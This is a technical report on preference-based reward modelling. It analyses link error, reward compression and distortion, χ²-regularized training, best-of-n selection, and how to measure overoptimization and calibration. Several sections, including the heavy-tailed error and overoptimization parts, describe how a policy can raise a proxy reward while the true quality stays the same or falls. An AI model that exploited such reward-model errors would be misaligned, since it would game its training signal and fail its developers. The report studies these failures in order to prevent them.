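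The original evidence for IPO comes from problems with three or four possible responses, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. In one experiment with four responses and β = 0.1, DPO chose a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time, while IPO chose a response that beats every rival 75% of the time. However, with unlimited labels and every pair compared equally often, DPO would choose the same response as IPO, because the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate. The difference may therefore come from sampling, uneven match-ups or incomplete training, and not from log-odds alone.

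### Sensitivity near 0 and 1

Near-unanimous preferences also cause problems because the derivative of the log-odds with respect to the preference probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows rapidly as p approaches 0 or 1. A small error in p therefore becomes a large error in the log-odds. Developers also need more labels to estimate the log-odds with the same precision near these extremes, since the standard error from n labels is about 1/√(np(1 − p)).

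| Preference probability | Log-odds | Derivative | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,001 | 100,100 |

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to the reward gap, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. The extra 2.3 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 10 at β = 1 and by about ten billion at β = 0.1. Under IPO, the same change in p adds only 0.009/β to the log odds, or 0.09 at β = 0.1.

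Errors in near-certain preferences also spread to other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options i, j and k, with no comparisons of i with j in the data. A Bradley–Terry model infers the missing preference by adding the log-odds of i over k to those of k over j.

In the paper's example, people prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time. Two trained models learn the second figure exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point in opposite directions, at 99.99% and 98.01%. The two models would look almost identical on the training pairs, but the first predicts that people prefer i to j 99.5% of the time, while the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints about 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

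Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link that approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. Its size at a given probability still depends on the assumed link. When one of the known probabilities is 0.99, a small error in it can produce an error in the inferred probability up to 25 times as large under a logistic link, 15 times under probit, and about 1,000 times under Cauchy. Heavy-tailed links are more sensitive because they require a much larger reward gap to produce a near-certain preference.

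One experiment tested the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on synthetic preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them, while the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. No examples compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference probability for this pair sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the data. But some jumps occurred where the theory does not predict high sensitivity, and the researchers suggest that the model's existing biases or optimization difficulties could be responsible. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can be unstable, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause.

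Their analysis implies that developers have to choose between modelling strong preferences faithfully and weakening them for stability. They also show that rankings of three or more options are less sensitive by their measure, though more expensive to collect. Comparing i directly with j removes the need to infer the preference between them.

### When the tilted policy has no normalizing constant

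With infinitely many possible responses, tilting can fail even though every preference probability is below 1. The following derivation is this report's own. It makes three assumptions:

- The true link is probit, and the noise difference has standard deviation 1.
- Annotators compare every response with one fixed response of average quality, whose reward we set to 0. The fitted reward of a response with true reward r is then g(r), its value on the distortion curve.
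- Under the reference policy, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s².

The normalizing constant of the tilted policy is the average of exp(g(r)/β) over this normal distribution. For large r, the probit distortion curve is close to r²/2 + log r + 0.92. The logarithm of the integrand is therefore approximately

(r²/2)(1/β − 1/s²) + (log r)/β + constant.

The normalizing constant is finite exactly when β is greater than s², which makes the quadratic term negative. If β is less than s², the integrand grows without limit. At β = s² the quadratic term vanishes, but the integrand still grows like a power of r. If the noise difference has standard deviation τ, the threshold is s²/τ², so β has to be larger when annotators are more consistent.

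The true reward has no such threshold, because its normalizing constant, exp(s²/(2β²)), is finite for every positive β. When the distorted reward's normalizing constant is infinite, the distorted objective has no upper bound and therefore no optimal policy.

The policy moves far from the reference well before β reaches the threshold. For s = 1, the win rate of a random response against the average one is uniform between 0 and 1, and the normalizing constant is exactly (c/β)/sin(c/β), where c = 3.14159… is the usual circle constant. This gives the following KL divergences:

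| β | KL with the true reward | KL with the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | 0.41 | 8.4 |
| 1.01 | 0.49 | 96 |

Reducing β from 1.1 to 1.01 has little effect on the KL divergence with the true reward but increases it more than tenfold with the fitted one. Setting a KL budget instead of β avoids this instability, because every finite budget corresponds to some β above the threshold.

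With a finite set of responses, the optimal policy always exists because its normalizing constant is a finite sum. Below the threshold, however, the best few responses make up most of that sum. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to a million responses whose true rewards are evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution with s = 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy puts 81% of the probability on the best response under the distorted reward, but 0.2% under the true reward. Similarly, the true rewards in the running example have variance 1.10 under the reference policy, so β = 1 is slightly below the Gaussian threshold, and the optimal policy under the probit distortion puts 90% of the probability on E.

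A bounded reward model also guarantees a finite constant, but the bound may then affect the policy more than β does. Even without a deliberate bound, the number of labels limits how large a finite gap can be. If annotators compare a response with the average one 10,000 times and it loses once, its fitted reward is 9.2, whereas its true reward under probit is 3.7. The data cannot reliably distinguish even better responses from that one.

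The threshold also depends on comparing every response with the same average response. If a linear reward model instead learns from broad comparisons whose feature differences are normally distributed, then by the link-violation theorem its only error is a scale error of at most 1.81, and the tilted policy exists for every positive β.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a more severe failure is possible, in which even a tight KL budget does not limit the fitted reward. It treats the fitted reward as the true reward plus an error, and calls a random variable X heavy-tailed if exp(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity with x for every t > 0, so the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. If the fitted reward has a finite mean and is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has mean fitted reward above M and KL divergence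 from the reference policy below ε.

The proof moves a little probability onto very high-scoring responses. Suppose the fitted reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for all t ≥ 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to one in 1,000 increases the mean fitted reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. Raising the probability of rewards above one million to one in 100,000 produces the same increase at a divergence of 0.0003. If the true reward is light-tailed, its mean can hardly change at such small divergences, so nearly all the gain in fitted reward is error.

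This result holds even if the error depends on the true reward. The paper assumes the two are independent when it shows the opposite result for light-tailed error, where the mean true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. It acknowledges that this assumption seems false in practice.

When the link error is monotone, the fitted reward is a function of the true reward, so the error is never independent of the true reward. The highest-scoring responses are also the best ones, whereas under the general theorem they can be worthless. In the Gaussian derivation above, the fitted reward has an approximately exponential tail, which is light by the paper's definition, so a fixed β can fail there even though a KL budget still works.

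A monotone distortion of the reward can still be unsafe. If the true reward has an exponential upper tail under the reference policy, the quadratic stretching from a probit link makes the fitted reward heavy-tailed. The theorem then applies, and some policies gain a large average fitted reward while their average true reward hardly changes, because they produce excellent responses only rarely. Noise with heavier tails than the logistic compresses extreme rewards, which helps prevent this failure.

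The reward models tested in the paper show little sign of heavy tails. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha were approximately normal with a longer lower tail. Its results on random token sequences were ambiguous. The paper also describes a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Sampling can miss very rare responses, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but these models also did not show the long upper tail that the probit derivation predicts.

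### χ²-regularization

Adding a χ²-divergence penalty to the KL penalty can limit the effect of extreme rewards more reliably than KL alone. The χ²-divergence is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over responses from the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses it because it grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy makes a rare response common. With the combined penalty, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. With KL alone, the ratio can be of order exp(R/β). For R = 10 and β = 1, these values are 11 and about 22,000.

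With the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, r̂(y) − t)/β,

with t chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward no longer appears in an exponent, the optimum exists for every positive β in the Gaussian derivation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the increase in mean fitted reward to sd(r̂) × √(2D), where D is the χ²-divergence and the standard deviation is under the reference policy. A fixed χ² budget therefore prevents unlimited gains in the fitted reward whenever its variance is finite, even if its tail is heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves related guarantees for a wider family of penalties, the Rényi divergences.

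On the five responses with the single-pair probit distortion and β = 1, the χ² penalty reduces the probability of E from 90% to 17%. The policy produces D 40% of the time, C 42%, B less than 1%, and A never. Its mean true reward is 2.74 at a KL divergence of 1.30, so the KL-regularized objective under the true reward is 1.43, compared with 0.50 for ordinary tilting and a maximum of 1.68. The penalty reduces the damage from the distortion but doesn't remove it, since tilting by the true reward would achieve a mean of 2.90 at the same KL divergence.

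Huang and colleagues turn their combined penalty into χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), and limits the resulting reward differences. Without this limit, the loss on unanimous labels would still keep falling as the losing response's probability went to zero.

They compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarization dataset, using three random seeds.

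| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the methods differ by less than the standard errors. χPO's advantage is that it still works when β is too small or training continues too long. Its theoretical guarantee assumes a bounded reward and labels that follow Bradley–Terry, so it does not cover link error. The error bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), which makes it weak when preferences are nearly certain. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, later updated), most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, and many alternatives have disappeared after one generation of models.

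### Compression among the best responses

Heavy-tailed noise and lapses prevent infinite rewards but make it hard to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. In the running example with a 10% lapse rate and comparisons only against A, the fitted gap between D and E is 0.37 instead of 1, so a small estimation error can reverse their order.

A formula in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how likely this is. If two scores are independent and normal, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the first is higher with probability

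Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

The paper applies the formula to the scores of correct and incorrect answers, but the formula also works for estimation errors in the scores of two particular responses. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the gap has its true size of 1, the reward model ranks E above D 99% of the time. This falls to 81% under the lapse distortion and 76% under Cauchy noise.

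Lowering β does not help, because it magnifies the estimation errors along with the compressed gap. The usual accuracy measures may also miss the problem, since most test pairs involve more ordinary responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the fitted reward's accuracy among high-quality responses largely determines how well the trained policy performs, because optimization favours those responses. Best-of-n has the same weakness at large n, when several draws are likely to be excellent.

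More labels reduce the errors, but the choice of pairs matters more. Suppose annotators compare D and E with A 100 times each, still with a 10% lapse rate. The fit ranks D above E in about 24% of such datasets. If they instead compare D and E directly 100 times, the better response wins 71% of the comparisons on average, and the fit gets the order wrong less than once in 10,000 datasets.

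## Predicting what best-of-n selects

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a link error that changes the distances between them but not their order does not affect which response best-of-n selects.

### Why only the order matters

Suppose the fitted reward is h(r(y)), where r is the true reward and h is strictly increasing. Both rewards then rank any set of draws in the same order, so best-of-n selects the same draw under either one. The two best-of-n policies are therefore identical for every n, whether the error is in scale or shape.

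The function h can also differ between prompts without changing what best-of-n selects, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. For example, annotators could be nearly deterministic on mathematics prompts and noisy on style prompts. The selection can change in a system that compares scores across prompts or with a fixed threshold, such as one that keeps sampling until a response scores above 5.

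If h is increasing, an extra draw either leaves the winner unchanged or replaces it with a response that is at least as good, so the mean true reward cannot fall as n grows. If quality does fall at large n, the cause must be an order error.

### The probability of each response

Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores at most t. (F is the reward's distribution function here, not the link.) If there are no ties, a given draw y wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F(r(y))^(n−1). Any of the n draws can win, so

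π_n(y)/π_ref(y) = n F(r(y))^(n−1),

where π_n is the best-of-n policy.

The usual KL formula follows from the response's quantile, u = F(r(y)). For a continuous reward, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy and has density n u^(n−1) under best-of-n. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, also derive a version for rewards with ties or finitely many values. If a draw scores at most t with probability F and strictly less than t with probability F₋, responses with score t become more likely by the factor (Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ)/(F − F₋). For the five responses and n = 4:

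| Response | Reference probability | F | F⁴ | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.656 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.922 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.08 |

The mean true reward is 2.16 and the KL divergence is 0.59 whether the scores come from the true reward, the probit distortion or the lapse distortion.

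Unlike β, n changes the divergence in steps. For a continuous reward, the divergence is 0.19 at n = 2, 0.43 at n = 3 and 0.64 at n = 4. A developer who wants a divergence between 0 and 0.19 has to mix best-of-n with the reference policy, for instance by using best-of-n on only some requests.

### The reward that best-of-n optimizes

The density ratio can be written as an exponential:

n F(r(y))^(n−1) = exp((n − 1) log F(r(y)) + log n).

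Best-of-n is therefore exponential tilting with a KL coefficient of 1/(n − 1) and the log of the response's quantile as the reward. This replaces the learned magnitudes with a fixed function of rank that is steep at the bottom of the ranking and almost flat at the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.30 to this reward, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds 0.10.

In the running example, best-of-4 has the same effect as tilting at β = 1 with reward gaps of 2.41 between A and B, 1.07 between B and C, 0.47 between C and D, and 0.15 between D and E. The true gaps are all 1. Best-of-n thus has a shape error that does not depend on the annotators. Between D and E, this error is larger than the error from a 10% lapse rate, which leaves a gap of 0.37.

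The next table compares best-of-4 with tilted policies at the same KL divergence. The distorted rewards are again the single-pair values.

| Method | β | A | B | C | D | E | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, any of the three rewards | – | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 2.16 |
| Tilting, true reward | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 2.27 |
| Tilting, probit distortion | 2.96 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 2.24 |
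| Tilting, lapse distortion | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.25 |

Best-of-4 has the lowest mean reward, even though link error affects only the last two rows. It avoids A better than any other method, but it also selects E least often. With β tuned to the right divergence, even the distorted rewards retain useful information about how much better E is, and best-of-n discards that information.

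The comparison can reverse if β is not tuned. With a KL coefficient of 1, best-of-4 achieves 1.57 on the KL-regularized objective under the true reward. Untuned tilting achieves 1.60 under the lapse distortion but only 0.50 under the probit distortion. Best-of-n is therefore safer when the reward's scale is unknown.

Best-of-n does badly when one response is far better than the rest. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 4 and 10, best-of-11 uses the whole KL budget of 1 and produces the best response 10% of the time. Its mean true reward is 3.37, compared with 4.09 for tilting by the true reward and 3.30 for tilting by the lapse-distorted reward. In this example, best-of-n therefore loses about as much reward by ignoring magnitudes as tilting does by using badly compressed ones.

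### Closeness to the KL-regularized optimum

Researchers often describe best-of-n as nearly optimal for its KL divergence. Whether this is true depends on the measure of success.

Win rate against the reference policy depends only on how the reward orders responses, and best-of-n does very well on this measure. For a continuous reward, the best of four draws beats a fresh draw with probability 4/5. The highest win rate any policy can reach at the same KL divergence is about 80.4%, achieved by tilting the reference policy by the reward's quantile, whereas best-of-n tilts it by the log of the quantile. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is also statistically and computationally optimal for win rate when the reward model is imperfect.

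Best-of-Poisson, a variant that randomizes the number of draws, comes closer than best-of-n to tilting by the quantile. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the selected quantile u as (λu + 1)exp(λ(u − 1)), where λ sets the strength of selection. As with best-of-n, its selection does not depend on reward magnitudes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that Best-of-Poisson improves little on ordinary best-of-n, probably because best-of-n is already effectively KL-regularized unless n grows exponentially.

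If the measure is mean reward, the answer depends on how rewards are distributed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, ask when best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum are exactly the same policy. For a single draw from a continuous distribution, they prove that the two match only if the reward has a maximum value b and its distribution function below b is

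F(t) = exp((t − b)/(β(n − 1))).

In other words, the responses' rewards fall short of the maximum by an exponentially distributed amount. The reward is then a constant plus a multiple of the log of its own quantile, so best-of-n's fixed transformation changes only the reward's scale and zero point. With d equally likely responses instead of a continuous distribution, the divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is negligible for d = 100.

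Real rewards need not have this shape, which has a skewness of −2. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model to score 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. The skewness of the scores ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, which is closer to a normal distribution's skewness of 0.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove a result for long outputs. They assume that tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) follow a Markov chain, so each depends only on a limited context, and that the reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring steps. If n grows exponentially with output length, the divergence between best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum, divided by the length, goes to zero. Shape errors don't change which output best-of-n selects, so it would approach the optimum for the true reward even if the developer only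 had a version distorted in this way.

The assumptions limit the practical value of this result. At a budget of 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer would need e¹⁰ (about 22,000) draws. The total divergence between the two policies can also keep growing while the divergence per token shrinks, and a judgement about a whole answer is rarely a sum of local scores.

### Soft best-of-n

Unlike standard best-of-n, the softened variant in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses reward magnitudes. It returns the i-th of n draws with probability proportional to exp(r(y_i)/β). For a fixed β, its output distribution approaches the tilted policy as n grows.

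The paper illustrates the advantage with three responses that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n falls short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50. At n = 4 its mean reward is 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the tilted policy at the same KL divergence. Soft best-of-n can come close to the tilted policy if n is large enough for the chosen β.

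This flexibility also makes soft best-of-n vulnerable to link error. In the running example with n = 2 and β = 1, its mean true reward is 1.41 when it selects using the true reward, 1.52 with the probit distortion and 1.36 with the lapse distortion. Ordinary best-of-2 gives 1.58 in all three cases. The probit distortion gives a higher mean true reward than selecting with the true reward itself because its larger reward gaps make the choice nearly deterministic, which also moves the policy further from the reference.

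The distortion affects the cost of sampling as well. The paper proves that the divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference policy divided by its squared mean. At β = 1, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after about 260 draws with the true reward, 80 with the lapse distortion and 3,900 with the probit distortion. With the probit distortion, all those extra draws bring the output closer to the wrong policy.

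### Adding two rewards together

Order invariance applies to a single reward. If a developer adds the scores of two reward models and selects the best of n by the sum, the ranking depends on the magnitudes of both scores.

Suppose one reward model measures helpfulness and the other safety, and annotators compared every response with a baseline whose true reward is 0 on both. The fitted rewards are then the single-pair values.

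| Response | True helpfulness | True safety | True sum | Fitted sum, probit link | Fitted sum, Cauchy link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but risky | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 10.36 | 2.47 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.84 | 3.74 |
| Brief and cautious | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.43 | 2.85 |

The balanced response has the highest true sum, but the risky one wins under the probit link because light-tailed noise stretches its single large advantage more than the balanced response's two moderate ones. With Cauchy noise, the balanced response wins, but the brief one scores higher than the risky one, so best-of-n selects the worse response when a draw contains only those two. Each reward model ranks all three responses correctly on its own criterion.

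Even a scale error can change the winner here. If both groups of annotators follow Bradley–Terry, but the safety annotators are twice as consistent as the helpfulness annotators, the fitted safety rewards are doubled. The brief response then has a sum of 5 and beats the risky one, which still has 4. A length penalty causes the same problem, because the effect of its weight depends on the reward's unit.

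### Order errors, ties and scoring noise

Best-of-n does not correct order errors. In the earlier example, where an uneven set of comparisons ranked the response at 3 above the one at 3.4, best-of-n would still rank the worse response higher, however large n is.

Best-of-n cannot distinguish between responses with the same reward. If a developer clips or rounds the rewards so that D and E tie, E can never make up more than 20% of the output, which is its share of their combined probability under the reference policy. The tie also caps the KL divergence at log(1/0.1) = 2.30 instead of 3.91. Choi and colleagues found many ties in expert ratings of news summaries, where 85–89% of the items in some sets shared the top score. Best-of-2 on these sets had a KL divergence below 0.10, about half the value from the usual formula.

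A compressed reward has few exact ties, but as the previous section showed, small scoring errors can reverse the ranking of responses with close scores, such as D and E. The resulting loss of true reward depends on n. Swapping D and E lowers the mean true reward from 2.16 to 2.14 at n = 4, but from 3.87 to 3.00 at n = 100, where nearly every set of draws contains D or E.

### Large n and the top of the ranking

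As n grows, best-of-n selects more often from the very top of the ranking. At n = 64, 47% of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about those top-scoring responses.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a way of auditing a reward model. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at score quantile u. The mean quality under best-of-n is then

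V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

V(n) provably cannot have more peaks and troughs than Q. If average quality never falls as the score rises, drawing more samples never lowers V(n). If average quality rises with the score and then falls near the top, V(n) has at most one peak. A strictly increasing distortion of the scores doesn't change Q.

Their theory assumes that the score equals a bounded true reward plus independent error. With Gaussian error, the quality of the best-of-n response approaches the highest possible as n grows. With exponential error tails, quality levels off. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually returns to that of a random draw, because a response with an extreme score almost certainly has an extreme error.

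The Gaussian case also applies to a compressed reward, because a distorted version of a bounded reward is still bounded and in the same order. Compression makes the errors larger relative to the signal, so quality improves more slowly, but it does not fall if the errors are Gaussian and equally large for all responses. Quality can fall if the errors are largest for bad responses. Gui and colleagues simulated such errors in six settings, and in four of them quality peaked and then fell. One of those four had a pairwise ranking accuracy of 0.828.

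They then looked for failures in public data with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, on five tasks with checkable answers. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32. The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on a Python programming task.

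- For Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32.
- For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, a single random draw was better than any larger n. At n = 32 their losses were 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points.

The researchers also tested whether the tail excess could predict where limiting n would help. They calculated it and chose a limit using half the prompts, then measured the benefit on the other half. Only 9 of 130 tests showed a clear benefit. The tail excess separated these from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference within sampling error. With so few positive cases, nearly all from one task, this is weak evidence for choosing the tail excess over ranking accuracy.

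In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, limiting n raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A soft best-of-n that used quantiles instead of scores produced nearly the same gain. This variant is also unaffected by monotone distortion, so a developer can soften the selection without relying on the reward's magnitudes.

Tail excess depends only on ranks, so it has the same value for the true reward and for any version of it with a shape error, including one that would make a KL-regularized policy collapse onto a single response. A good tail excess is therefore not evidence that the link is right. It also covers only the values of n tested. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of responses can rule out a decline at larger n, because an error in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n is about 1/δ.

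*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a different remedy, a regularized best-of-n that discourages responses unlikely under the reference policy. In the paper's analysis, this method's performance does not fall as n grows.

### Gold reward and the number of comparisons

The best-known measurements of such declines come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to measure the true reward of every response. According to Aouad and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, but did not find a clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

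Aouad and colleagues studied that effect with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then measured the gold reward that best-of-n (with n up to 8,192) and exponential tilting (at many strengths) achieved on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each number of comparisons M, they recorded the highest average gold reward that each method reached.

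This peak grew roughly as √log M. For the smallest reward model, the table gives the R² of four fits, which is the share of the variation in peak reward that each fit explains.

| Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Noiseless | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| Bradley–Terry noise | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
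| Bradley–Terry noise | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. Returns diminish quickly in both cases. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

The case for √log M also rests on a theoretical model in which gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most

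σ√(2 min{κ, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where κ is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. A budget much larger than log(pM) therefore adds nothing to the guaranteed maximum and increases the risk of overoptimization.

The noiseless labels are an extreme case of link error. The response with the higher gold reward always won, so the true link was a step function, but the researchers trained the reward models with the logistic loss. Tilting still followed nearly the same growth curve as best-of-n. This fits the earlier finding that most of the harm from link error comes from scale, because the researchers removed any scale error by choosing the best tilting strength for each reward model. They needed the gold reward to do this. A developer who relies on human annotators has no gold reward for choosing β, and would need to estimate the link error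 from the comparisons.

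## Measuring link error in a reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the response that annotators preferred has the higher score. This measure depends only on the order of the two scores, so it does not reveal scale or shape errors. In the running example, the true reward, the probit distortion and the lapse distortion all rank A to E correctly, so they have the same accuracy on any set of labels. But at β = 1 they lead to policies that produce E 20%, 90% and 9% of the time, respectively. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as accuracy, because comparisons supervise only reward differences.

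### Reliability curves

A score gap of d is also a prediction that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response with probability σ(d). An auditor can test these predictions in four steps:

1. Collect labelled pairs that played no part in training.
2. Subtract the lower score from the higher one in each pair, and group pairs with similar gaps into bins.
3. Calculate how often annotators preferred the higher-scoring response in each bin.
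4. Plot these rates against the average gaps, next to the logistic curve.

The result is a reliability curve. The second step needs care because many datasets store the winner in a fixed position. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset in which the second item always wins, so the reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range. Half the range is enough for a symmetric link if the auditor orders each pair by score. Ordering by label would give an observed rate of 100% in every bin.

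Departures from the logistic curve are easier to see if the auditor converts the observed rates to log-odds, which turns the curve into a straight line with slope 1. A constant slope of 0.5 would suggest a scale error, with fitted gaps twice as large as the labels support. A bend suggests that the link has a different shape.

The table shows the curve for the running example when annotators compare all pairs equally often. The local slope is the change in observed log-odds from the previous row (or from zero, for the first row) divided by the change in predicted gap.

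| True link | Steps apart | Predicted gap | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 1 | 1.77 | 85.4% | 84.1% | 0.94 |
| Probit | 2 | 3.56 | 97.2% | 97.7% | 1.17 |
| Probit | 3 | 5.34 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 1.60 |
| Probit | 4 | 7.08 | 99.92% | 99.997% | 2.16 |
| Lapse rate 10% | 1 | 0.79 | 68.8% | 70.8% | 1.12 |
| Lapse rate 10% | 2 | 1.59 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 1.00 |
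| Lapse rate 10% | 3 | 2.38 | 91.6% | 90.7% | 0.76 |
| Lapse rate 10% | 4 | 3.17 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 0.47 |

Both curves cross the logistic one, because maximum likelihood sets the scale to fit the labels best overall. A uniform slope far from 1 therefore usually has a cause other than link error, such as overfitting or a later rescaling of the scores.

The bend is evidence about the link, but the fitted rewards may be more or less accurate than the bend suggests. Under probit, the curve bends strongly even though the rewards behind this table are nearly proportional to the true ones. If annotators had compared every response only with A, the curve would match the logistic one exactly, but the rewards would have a severe shape error. An auditor can expose that error by testing kinds of pairs that were missing from the training data. For example, the rewards fitted to probit comparisons with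 A put E 3.75 above D, which predicts that annotators prefer E 98% of the time, but they prefer it only 84% of the time.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, defines it as the average absolute difference between predicted and true preference probabilities. The true probabilities are unknown, so *RewardUQ* uses the observed rate in each bin instead. The ECE is only 0.7 percentage points for the probit rows and 1.6 points for the lapse rows. Errors near certainty add little to the ECE because a large difference in log-odds there is a tiny difference in probability. These errors also take many labels to detect. At three steps under probit, it takes about 1,600 pairs in that bin alone to separate the predicted rate from the observed rate by two standard errors.

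### Reading slopes from an isotonic fit

Observed rates sometimes fall from one bin to the next by chance, although a true link never decreases. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, sorts the observations by predicted gap and looks for neighbours in the wrong order. It replaces them with their average and repeats until no violations remain. Here is an invented example with 200 held-out pairs in each bin:

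| Predicted gap | Higher-scoring response preferred | Observed rate | Isotonic fit | Log-odds of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 124 | 62% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 146 | 73% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 142 | 71% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 2.0 | 170 | 85% | 85% | 1.73 |
| 3.0 | 184 | 92% | 92% | 2.44 |
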